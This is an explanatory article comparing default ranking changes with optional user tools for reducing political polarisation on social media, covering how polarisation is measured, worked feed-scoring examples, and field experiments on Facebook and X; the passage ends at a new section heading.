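# Changing the Feed or Giving Users a Choice: Ranking Changes and Optional Tools for Reducing Political Polarisation

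## Polarisation and personalised feeds

Most large social media platforms show each user a feed, a list of posts that software has chosen and ordered for that person. A platform that wants its users to be less hostile to political opponents can try two approaches. A ranking change alters how the software chooses and orders posts, which affects what people see whether or not they asked for it. An optional tool, such as a button or a second feed, leaves the existing feed alone and shows other viewpoints only to people who use it. Researchers have tested both approaches on real users. Understanding their results requires knowing what they mean by hostility, how they measure it, and what a feed does.

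### Disliking the other side

Political scientists call this hostility affective polarisation, meaning dislike and distrust of the opposing side. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, trace it to party loyalty working as a social identity. People who think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans see others as members of an in-group or an out-group, and psychologists have long known that even trivial group labels make people feel warmly towards insiders and think poorly of outsiders.

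Disagreement over policy is different from dislike of the other side. The University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization*, an online guide to the survey data, describes two people who hold nearly the same views on taxes or immigration and still think each other selfish or untrustworthy. The two kinds of polarisation are connected, since in experiments people dislike the other side's candidate more when that candidate is made to look more extreme. But Iyengar and colleagues note that dislike can grow while policy differences shrink, and that scholars still argue over whether ordinary Americans have moved apart on policy.

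Affective polarisation is also distinct from people mixing mainly with their own side. A Democrat in a heavily Democratic city may have no Republican friends but not dislike Republicans, while another may have Republican in-laws and loathe them. A feature that shows people more posts from opponents changes how much they encounter the other side, so researchers need to measure separately whether it reduces dislike.

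Some surveys try to measure dislike of the other party by asking people how they would feel if their child married one of its supporters. In 1960 only 4–5% of Americans said they would be upset, but by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. Part of this is distaste for politics in general, since opposition falls sharply when respondents are told that the future son- or daughter-in-law rarely talks about politics.

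### The feeling thermometer

Researchers usually measure feelings towards political parties with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The longest series comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reproduces the wording, which describes ratings above 50 as favourable, ratings below 50 as unfavourable, and 50 as neither warm nor cold. Researchers subtract the respondent's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. Someone who rates their own party 70 and the other 20 has a gap of 50.

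The gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party has grown almost entirely because ratings of the other party fell. According to the University of Arizona's figures, the average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 in 1978 to 20.6 in 2024, while the average rating of people's own party barely changed, from 70.7 to 70.1.

The gap can also narrow for an unwelcome reason, as it did between 2012 and 2016, when people came to like their own party less but did not like the other party any more than before. So when an experiment reports a smaller gap, it is worth checking which rating changed.

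The thermometer has other limits. Good Authority warns against reading a low score as hatred, which the question does not measure, and adds that respondents may be thinking of party leaders and activists more than of their neighbours. People who fill in the survey themselves also rate the other party about 6–8 points lower than people who answer to an interviewer. The ANES moved partly online in 2012 and wholly online in 2020, so some of the recorded rise in animosity could be an artefact of the change in survey method. In *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, Tyler and Iyengar (2023) checked for this and other possible distortions, such as an excess of strong partisans among those who agree to take part. They concluded that the online surveys had moderately inflated the trend but that animosity had still grown.

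Many experiments report effects in standard deviations instead of points. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that asked different questions. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* puts the standard deviation of the American gap at 26.7 points in 1978. By its figures, the average gap rose from 27.4 points that year to 56.3 in 2020, or by 28.9 points, which is 1.08 standard deviations.

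There is no fixed conversion between standard deviations and points, however. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested altered feeds on 9,386 people, reports a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations and one of 1.5 points. Using the 1978 spread, 1.5 points would be about 0.056 standard deviations, twice as much. The 0.027 refers to an index that combines thermometer ratings with answers about being friends with opponents, and the spread of opinion in a 2024 sample need not match that of 1978. Where a study gives both figures, the one in points is easier to picture.

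### Two yardsticks

Is 1.5 points a lot? One way to judge is to set it against the long-run trend. Stray and colleagues use a figure of about 0.6 points a year for the growth of the American gap over the past four decades, and the published series bear that out, give or take a tenth:

| Source | Period | Gap at start | Gap at end | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1978–2016 | 22.6 | 40.9 | 0.48 |
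| University of Arizona | 1978–2024 | 22.7 | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Tyler and Iyengar | 1980–2020 | 24 | 51 | 0.68 |
| Boxell and colleagues | 1978–2020 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 0.69 |

The gaps in the bottom row are larger partly because Boxell and colleagues left out people who name a party only when pressed. When they fitted a straight line through all their surveys instead of joining the end points, the slope was 0.56 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.75). They call the line a convenient summary, since the real series does not rise steadily.

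The benchmark is also American. In a comparison of twelve rich democracies, polarisation rose fastest in the United States, and the estimated trend was downward in six countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan.

By this measure, a 1.5-point reduction equals two and a half years of growth in polarisation. This comparison only conveys the size of the effect. An experiment compares people who received an intervention with people who did not at the same moment, so a difference between them does not predict that the country would return to its level of two and a half years earlier.

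The other yardstick is what deliberate attempts to reduce animosity usually achieve. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies, including correcting false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents, and calls for civility from party leaders. Most were single sessions, and on average they shifted feelings by 5.4 points on the 101-point scale. Three quarters of that effect had gone after a week, according to Dartmouth's summary of the work, *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). That leaves about 1.4 points, and almost nothing remained within two weeks.

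The team then ran two experiments of its own to test whether more treatment would help. One gave 3,500 people several treatments in a single sitting, and the other gave more than 5,000 people a repeat treatment later as a booster. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions.

The comparison with feed experiments is imperfect because the 5.4 points measure feelings towards the other party alone, whereas the 0.6-point trend measures the gap. This makes little difference in the American case, because Boxell and colleagues found that ratings of other parties fell by 6.2 points a decade, nearly the same pace. The difference in timing matters more. Researchers typically measure a single-session treatment soon after it ends, when its effect is at its peak, while a changed feed keeps working for as long as the platform leaves it in place. Stray and colleagues therefore argue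 that a small effect from a feed can be worth more than a large one from a session. The argument is sound but limited, because their participants still had the altered feeds when they answered the last survey, so the result describes people under continuing treatment.

### How a personalised feed works

Personalisation means choosing and ordering content for each user using data about that user. Laura Edelson and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compared five major platforms and found that they all build feeds in much the same way.

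A platform hosts far more posts than anyone could read, so the software first selects a smaller pool of candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a lightweight model that cuts the pool to roughly 500 posts. The code that X has published for its main feed draws on two sources, the accounts a user follows and a worldwide collection of other posts.

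Models then estimate how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each candidate. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain a classic method. The software gives each user and each item a position in a space of perhaps 20 to 100 dimensions, and the better the two positions line up, the higher the predicted interest. The software derives these unlabelled dimensions from records of who engaged with what, so one of them may track party loyalty even if no engineer gave the software information about parties.

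The software then turns the predictions into a single score. When Twitter, as X then was, released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* summarised it: multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results. In symbols,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the value the platform sets on it. X's current system also combines weighted predictions.

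The weights can change which post ranks first, even when the user and the posts stay the same. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a post that insults the other party and a 5% chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the insult scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so the insult ranks first. If a reply counts only 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the insult 0.09, so the photo ranks first.

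The software then sorts the posts by score and makes adjustments, such as spacing out posts from the same author and fitting in advertisements. What the user does while scrolling becomes data for the next round. On X, according to Social Media Today, the system bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with. Users who spend a week replying angrily to posts can therefore find their feeds filled with more posts that anger them the next week.

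Platforms use such reactions to measure what people enjoy because they are easy to record, but the measure is a poor one for political content. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them.

### Who narrows the view

A feed that learns from its user's reactions may show that user less and less from the other political side. This narrowing by the system is called a filter bubble. In selective exposure, people do the narrowing themselves by following, clicking and reading what they already agree with. The results can look identical from outside, since both can fill a feed with opinions the user shares.

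The loop described above also makes the causes hard to separate. A conservative who never clicks on liberal posts may be avoiding them, or she may never be shown any. De Pasquale and colleagues list this ambiguity among the biases in the data from which recommender systems learn. Evidence on people's own tastes does not resolve it. In a 2019 review, Iyengar and colleagues cited some studies in which Americans picked partisan news and others in which they mostly picked neutral sources.

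The choice between a ranking change and an optional tool depends partly on how much the software, rather than users' own choices, narrows what they read. If the software does most of the narrowing, many users would read opposing views that reached them, and a ranking change can deliver those views to everyone at once. An optional tool can also help, but only those who notice it and take the trouble to use it.

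If users' own choices narrow their feeds more than the algorithm does, an optional tool will mainly attract people who were already curious about other views. A ranking change will show unfamiliar posts to people who scroll past them, and the system will treat the scrolling as lack of interest and score such posts lower next time, unless the platform overrides this. Users' choices and the algorithm can also both narrow the same person's feed. For example, the economist Ro'ee Levy reported in 2021 that Facebook's feed limited posts from opposing news outlets that users had agreed to follow.

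Hostile content may be a bigger problem than a narrow feed, though. Someone who sees many posts from the other side, all of them insulting, is not in a bubble but has good reason to grow more hostile. Milli and colleagues explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan content, as well as hostility towards the out-group, but it also risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people meet only views like their own. The same change can apparently make a feed both calmer and narrower, so a platform has to decide whether it is trying to reduce hostility or broaden what people see.

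### Cause and harm

Researchers disagree about how much social media causes affective polarisation. The review by Iyengar and colleagues describes one study which found that internet access raised it slightly, and another which found that it had grown most among the Americans least likely to be online. Across countries, Boxell and colleagues found that growth in the share of people getting news online had a weak or negative association with polarisation, while division among political elites had one of the strongest positive associations. Some feed experiments have found no detectable effect on polarisation, and others have found small reductions. This evidence counts against social media being the main cause of the rise in the United States, which began decades before the platforms existed. A different feed might still reduce polarisation somewhat, because a remedy does not have to act on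 the original cause.

Scholars also disagree about how much harm partisan dislike does. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America* describes some who foresee dire consequences for democracy, some who doubt that hostility to opponents weakens support for democratic norms, and a cautious group in between. Good Authority suggests that this dislike is partly rational, because the parties offer voters increasingly different visions for the country.

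The effects outside politics are easier to show. In an experiment described by Iyengar and colleagues, participants chose between two school pupils for a scholarship, and about 80% of partisans on each side picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the other party's applicant had clearly better grades, the chance of a partisan choosing that applicant never rose above 30%.

The feeling thermometer is least informative about political violence. The altered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties but had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, so a platform concerned mainly with violence would have to measure that directly.

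## What separates a ranking change from an optional tool

Ranking changes and optional tools are both meant to reduce polarisation. A ranking change alters a user's feed even if the user does nothing, whereas an optional tool leaves the feed as it was unless the user chooses to use it.

A ranking change applies by default, meaning users get it without choosing anything. It is still a ranking change if the platform announces it and lets users turn it off. An optional tool has to change what a person sees. A pop-up request to be civil, shown before people post, does not do that, so it is neither a ranking change nor an optional tool.

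Saveski, Gillani and colleagues built a browser extension that let Twitter users swap their own feed for a stranger's. Their 2021 paper, *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media*, calls such tools "orthogonal" to changes in personalisation algorithms, so a platform could adopt either, both or neither. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) also puts algorithmic design and user controls under separate headings in its work on feeds.

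### The same ten posts, twice

Suppose Anna sees ten posts by supporters of the other party. In one case, they appear when she opens the app because the platform has re-ordered everyone's feed. In the other, they appear because she pressed a button marked "see the other side". The posts and their order are identical. If only the posts mattered, her feelings towards the other party would change by the same amount in both cases.

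One reason they might not is that the two versions reach different readers. In the re-ordered version, Anna could be anyone with an account, including someone who avoids politics or is already furious with the other party, whereas in the button version she is someone curious enough to press it. Curious people may respond more warmly to what they read, or they may have had little hostility to begin with. Either way, experiments on the button and the ranking would average over different readers.

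After pressing the button, Anna also knows that the posts come from opponents, whereas in the re-ordered feed she may take them for ordinary popular posts. Knowing this could help if she is trying to understand her opponents, but it could also put her on guard. Saveski and colleagues cite research in which political labels on content made existing divides worse.

The optional tool is also easier to stop using. With the button, Anna can go back to her own feed after two posts if they annoy her. In the re-ordered feed she can scroll past them, but she will see more tomorrow unless she finds a setting or leaves the platform. An easy exit protects her from a bad experience, but it also limits how much she reads. She also has to remember to use the button each evening, whereas the new ranking applies whenever she opens the app.

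The button changes one person's screen, while re-ordering everyone's feed changes how many readers each author reaches. Authors who notice that conciliatory posts now reach more readers may write more of them. Anna's friends will also be reading similar posts and may talk to her about them. These indirect effects could also be harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) warn in *Bridging Systems* that a post may improve relations when one person sees it but not when ten million do.

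Finally, Anna reads in a different frame of mind. After pressing the button she expects to meet opponents, whereas in the re-ordered feed she was looking for a friend's holiday photos. There is some evidence that framing matters. Before their first swap, half of the feed-swapping extension's users saw an extra line asking them to think of a disagreement with a friend if they came across something they disliked. Among those who then read an opposing feed, people who had seen the line scored 7.9 points higher on a 100-point question about understanding why others might hold such views. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 15.3, so the true effect could be close to zero. Everyone in the comparison had chosen to swap feeds, so it tests the effect of framing but not the effect of choosing.

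That effect would be hard to isolate in any experiment, because researchers can randomly assign who gets a re-ordered feed or who is offered a button, but not who wants to press it.

### Three meanings of "changing personalisation"

People who want platforms to change personalisation may want less use of data about the user, ranking for a different goal, or more variety in each user's feed. These changes can have quite different effects, and a platform could make each one the default or offer it as an option.

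The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill proposed in the US Congress, is meant to reduce how much data algorithms use. *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains that the bill separates "opaque" algorithms, which draw on a user's history, location and engagement, from "input-transparent" ones. Large platforms would have to let users switch easily between the two. The article quotes the journalist Adi Robertson's objection that the bill would not stop a company from filling the feed with inflammatory content. A feed that used no data about Anna could still show her the posts that provoked the most arguments that day.

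Ranking for a different goal means keeping the data but changing what the software tries to achieve with it. The goal that matters most for polarisation is bridging, which means favouring content that people on opposing sides both value, or that shows traits such as curiosity and compassion. Ovadya and Thorburn propose giving bridging a weight in the ranking formula alongside relevance and engagement. In the simplest version, the platform adds one term to its existing score:

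new score = old score + w × b,

where b measures how strongly a post bridges the divide and w is the weight that the platform gives to bridging.

In an invented example, Anna is interested in schools and Ben likes fishing. Both are likely to reply to an insulting post about the other party, which scores 0.54 for each of them under the old formula. Two other posts, one about school funding and one about a polluted river, have won approval from both parties, so each has a bridging value of 0.6. The platform sets w at 0.5, which adds 0.30 to the score of each of these two posts.

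| Post | Bridging value | Anna, old score | Anna, new score | Ben, old score | Ben, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| School funding | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Polluted river | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The old formula puts the insult first for both Anna and Ben. The new one puts the school post first for Anna and the river post first for Ben. It favours bridging content in both feeds, which are still personalised.

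Bridging may even require more data about users. To find posts that both sides approve of, a platform has to know or guess which side each user is on. Ovadya and Thorburn include collecting data on relations between groups among the practical steps. A platform could avoid some of this by judging the posts themselves, for example with a model that estimates how contemptuous a post is. But campaigners for privacy and campaigners for bridging can both demand a change to personalisation while wanting nearly opposite things.

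Adding variety means putting more views into each user's feed, usually by including more posts from the other side. This differs from bridging, though the two are easy to confuse. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that the amount of opposing content people see is a poor measure of bridging, because in some settings such content makes people hold their existing views more firmly. A feed in which half the posts are opponents' insults is varied but does no bridging. Conversely, puppy videos may win approval from both parties, but they add no political variety and may not improve political debate.

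A trial of one kind of ranking change is weak evidence about the others. If removing personal data from a feed did not change hostility, a bridging formula might still reduce it. If a feed with more posts from the opposing side made people angrier, it would be worth checking which posts they saw before giving up on ranking changes in general.

### Nudges and boosts

Behavioural scientists make a seemingly similar distinction between nudges and boosts, which Herzog and Hertwig (2024) compare in *Boosting*. A nudge steers people's behaviour by changing how their choices are presented, without removing any option, as when a canteen places fruit at eye level. A boost improves people's skills so that they can choose well. One example is teaching them to check an unfamiliar website by searching for what others say about it. People may not notice a nudge, but a boost needs their attention and cooperation.

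Ranking changes resemble nudges, and optional tools resemble boosts. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, count the position of options in a list, and whether people have to opt in or out, among the "architectural" nudges. A feed is a list, and most people take the one they are given. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of psychological tools for the online world, suggests that this is because people may read a default as a recommendation or as the way things already are. The review cites a meta-analysis in which preselecting an option had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large compared with most results in this field. That figure measures whether people accept an option, so it suggests that many users would keep a new default feed, but it does not show how much their feelings would change.

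A ranking change differs from a nudge in several ways. By the standard definition, people must be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense. A new ranking with no off switch doesn't meet that definition, since Anna cannot easily find posts that the software has moved far down her feed or left out. A change like that is closer to an editor's decision about what to print. Nudges are also meant to change behaviour, such as by getting people to save more for retirement, whereas a ranking change to reduce polarisation is meant to change how people feel about each other.

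Most optional tools don't fit well in the category of boosts, because they teach nothing. Herzog and Hertwig expect the effect of a long-term boost to last after the intervention ends, because the person has learned a skill. If a platform withdraws a button that fetches opposing posts, Anna may be no better at finding them herself. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes a learning companion for social media users and classes a feed layout that makes different opinions easy to explore as a nudge, although users still decide whether to explore them. An optional tool can also contain a nudge. The line about disagreeing with a friend appeared inside an optional tool, but it was a reminder, which Hertwig and colleagues would class as an "educative" nudge.

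The closest match for an optional tool is self-nudging, in which people arrange their own surroundings to steer themselves. Herzog and Hertwig count this as a kind of boost. Their example is one sec, an app that makes users wait a few seconds before opening apps they have said they want to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less. *Citizens Versus the Internet* extends the idea to people who change their own default settings or install a browser widget that tracks whether their reading is as balanced as they would like.

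A tool for seeing opposing views fits this description if Anna wants to read more widely and understands what the tool does. The second condition can be hard to meet. *Citizens Versus the Internet* warns that a platform's design can give people an illusion of control. In November 2026 the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* reported on a review of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student. Moy found that most offer some direct control over personalisation, but the controls are limited and vary widely, and their effects on the feed are little understood. Someone who presses "not interested" on a political post may not know whether this hides one post, one author or a whole subject.

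Whether a feature is a nudge or a boost depends on how it influences people, while whether it is a ranking change or an optional tool depends on who has to act before it takes effect, so the two distinctions sort the same features differently. Herzog and Hertwig say that boosts are unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to take them up, and the same is true of optional tools.

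### Hard cases

Many real features start like a ranking change but work like an optional tool, or the reverse. The table sorts six of them, with a simple button at the top for comparison.

| Feature | Who sets the change in motion | What changes | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button that opens a separate feed of opposing posts | The user, each time | Nothing in the main feed | Optional tool |
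| Chronological feed as the default | The platform | The order of everyone's posts | Ranking change |
| Chronological feed as a setting | The user | The order of that user's posts | Optional tool that works by re-ordering |
| Slider that re-weights the ranking | The user | The formula that scores that user's posts | Optional tool that works by re-ordering |
| Offer to follow opposing news outlets | The platform makes the offer and the user accepts | The accounts that supply posts, but not the formula | Between the levers |
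| Third-party feed, chosen once and then read passively | The user, once | The whole ranking, which another organisation now controls | Optional tool at first, then closer to a ranking change |
| Browser extension that re-ranks the feed | The user installs it, but someone else may choose the ranking | The order of that user's posts | Depends on who chooses the ranking |

Ranking changes and optional tools differ in who starts the change and whether it alters the main feed. A new default is set by the platform and changes the feed itself, while the button is used only by choice and leaves the main feed as it was. The mixed cases fall between the two because a user starts the change, but it works through the ranking.

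A chronological feed can use the same software whether it is the default or an optional setting, and a user who turns it on may see exactly what she would have seen by default. But a default also reaches people who never open the settings menu, so the two versions could have very different effects on a whole population.

An optional tool can also change the ranking itself. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested a news recommender that used people's slider settings directly in its formula for ranking articles. A slider like this can do anything to one person's feed that a ranking change can, including making it narrower if the person wants that.

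The effect of an offer to follow opposing outlets, like the one in Levy's Facebook experiment, depends on both the user's choice and the feed's ranking. The user decides whether to follow an outlet, but the ranking may then limit how many of its posts the user sees, as Levy found. A disappointing result may therefore be due to the ranking rather than the offer.

When someone chooses a feed only once, the difference between an optional tool and a ranking change can become less clear over time. Schwarz's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes Bonsai, a tool that Princeton researchers made so that people could create their own feeds from scratch. Someone who has just built a feed knows what is in it and why. Six months later she may be scrolling through it out of habit, with no more thought than she would give a platform's default, though she still differs from most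 users in having wanted such a feed.

The browser extension matters most for reading the evidence, because researchers outside the platforms often use one to test new rankings. If Anna installs an extension because she wants a calmer feed, it is an optional tool. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants agreed to join a study and installed an extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, but Stray and colleagues assigned each of them a ranking. The control group also installed the extension but kept the platform's usual order, so the differences between the groups come from the rankings and not from the decision to install. The experiment is therefore evidence about ranking changes, though only among people willing to take part in such a study. It also leaves out most of the knock-on effects of changing everyone's feed, because nearly all other users, including the people writing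 the posts, still had their old feeds.

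## How ranking changes work and what field experiments found

Researchers have tried five main kinds of ranking change on real users: chronological order, fewer posts from like-minded sources, demotion of hostile posts, promotion of bridging posts, and added news. Some changes reduced hostility slightly, and others had no detectable effect.

### What each change does

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without using predictions. This removes the advantage insults gain from provoking replies, but also any advantage thoughtful posts had. Accounts that post all day take up more of the feed.

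To show fewer like-minded posts, a platform has to estimate its users' politics. For an experiment in 2020, Facebook's software gave each user a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and each page the average score of its followers. Pages at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and pages at 0.6 or above as conservative. Facebook then ranked everything from the user's own side lower in the feed. Because the ranking depended on a post's source and not its text, a liberal user saw fewer holiday photos from liberal friends as well as fewer political posts.

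Demoting hostile posts requires assessing their text. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, turned measures that social scientists use to study anti-democratic attitudes into a goal for ranking. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can then check each post for signs of those attitudes as the feed loads.

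A platform can also insert news that it would not otherwise have selected. Stray and colleagues tested a version that drew on 95 outlets with good reliability ratings. It gave left-leaning outlets a quarter of the weight, moderate ones half and right-leaning ones a quarter, and it picked stories similar to what the user had recently seen. The added posts could make up at most 15% of what a user saw in a day.

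Bridging-based ranking has two main forms. One looks for constructive language. Perspective, a text-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates posts for six such qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A ranker can sort posts by the average of the six. It can also subtract points for bad qualities, as one of the tested versions did:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity,

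where manipulation covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on identity. The weakness of this approach is that a courteous post can still be false or one-sided.

The other form promotes posts that both sides approve of. Suppose Republicans would give one post 5 out of 5 and Democrats would give it 1, while both would give a second post 3. Both posts average 3, so ranking by the average would treat them equally. A bridging ranker uses the lower rating, which is 1 for the first post and 3 for the second, so the second ranks higher. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts, relies on the same idea. Stray's team had no real ratings, so they asked a language model to guess how interesting and valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. They did not systematically check its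 guesses.

### How the weight changes the order

Just as a platform can add a term for bridging to its engagement score, it can subtract one for hostility:

score = predicted engagement − w × hostility,

where w is the weight the platform gives to hostility. The table applies it to four invented posts, with each post's place in the feed in brackets.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Hostility | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
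|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.54 (1st) | 0.27 (3rd) | 0.09 (4th) | −0.18 (4th) |
| Sharp criticism of a tax plan | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.40 (2nd) | 0.31 (1st) | 0.25 (2nd) | 0.16 (3rd) |
| News of a road closure | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 (3rd) | 0.30 (2nd) | 0.30 (1st) | 0.30 (1st) |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 (4th) | 0.20 (4th) | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.20 (2nd) |

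With no weight on hostility, the insult ranks first. At a weight of 0.3, it drops to third and the criticism of the tax plan ranks first. At 0.5, the insult is last. At 0.8, the criticism also falls below the holiday photo, although it is ordinary political argument that the software rates as mildly hostile.

Two posts swap places when w equals the difference in their predicted engagement divided by the difference in their hostility. For the insult and the criticism, that is 0.14 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.23. For the criticism and the photo, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. Between those values, the platform demotes insults but still ranks political criticism above holiday photos. Raising w also has a commercial cost, since the predicted engagement of the top post falls from 0.54 to 0.40 and then to 0.30.

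The experiments used cruder methods than this formula, mostly because outside researchers cannot see a platform's engagement predictions. They moved, replaced or added posts within the batch the platform had already chosen.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

The first large tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation did not detectably change.

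Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran a parallel experiment with 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. They demoted like-minded sources as strongly as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Those sources' share of views fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Less than half of the freed space went to sources from the other side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. The rest went to sources with no clear leaning. People also partly resisted the change by reacting to like-minded posts at a higher rate when they saw them.

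None of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed detectably. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more across all eight measures, but not smaller effects that would still be several times the size of those later experiments found. For affective polarisation, however, they estimated that their sample could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.019. This experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that cutting like-minded sources by a third does little to reduce dislike of the other party, at least over three months.

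Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people also get political information from television, friends and elsewhere. Opinions are hard to shift during a presidential campaign. The experiment also could not undo the effects of years of Facebook use, and seeing more like-minded content might increase polarisation even if seeing less does not reduce it.

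Later papers from the same project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarisation. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation and again found no change in attitudes. But this was a small change to the feed. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that it removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

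The main criticism of the Meta studies is that the algorithmic feed they used for comparison may not have been typical. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. The chronological-feed paper did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, the critics estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during this period. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, which would have made the everyday algorithm look better than it was.

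Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had partly allowed for this, writing that their results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. That is a weak defence, because readers would not learn from it that the comparison had changed midway. But the criticism weakens the findings about misinformation more than those about polarisation. In the like-minded experiment, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes should have affected both. The difference between the groups still shows what demoting like-minded sources did, though under unusual conditions.

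Critics also worry about Meta's role. Under the agreement, the company could not block publication, and the academics took no money from it. But the academics could study only what Meta allowed, using Meta's measuring tools. Rizoiu recalls that the project's independent evaluator called this "independence by permission". Later researchers avoided the problem by working without the platforms.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

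*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to show that re-ranking a real feed by its content could change affective polarisation. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to alter the feeds of X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

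The 1,256 people who completed the study spent three days with their normal feed and seven days in which the extension altered the feed for everyone except the control groups. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the user's own political side. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

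On the feeling thermometer, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer than the control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder (95% interval −4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. They are more persuasive together because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. The study detected no difference between how Democrats and Republicans responded.

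Some participants also rated their emotions through the extension as they scrolled. Those shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The team measured feelings towards the other party only once after the experiment, the next day, so it is unknown how long the warmer feelings lasted.

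The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X, or in how often people liked or reposted posts. That is encouraging for a platform, but a sample this size could miss commercially important losses. The sample was also unusually political. The team accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed among the people accepted.

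### Turning X's own algorithm on and off

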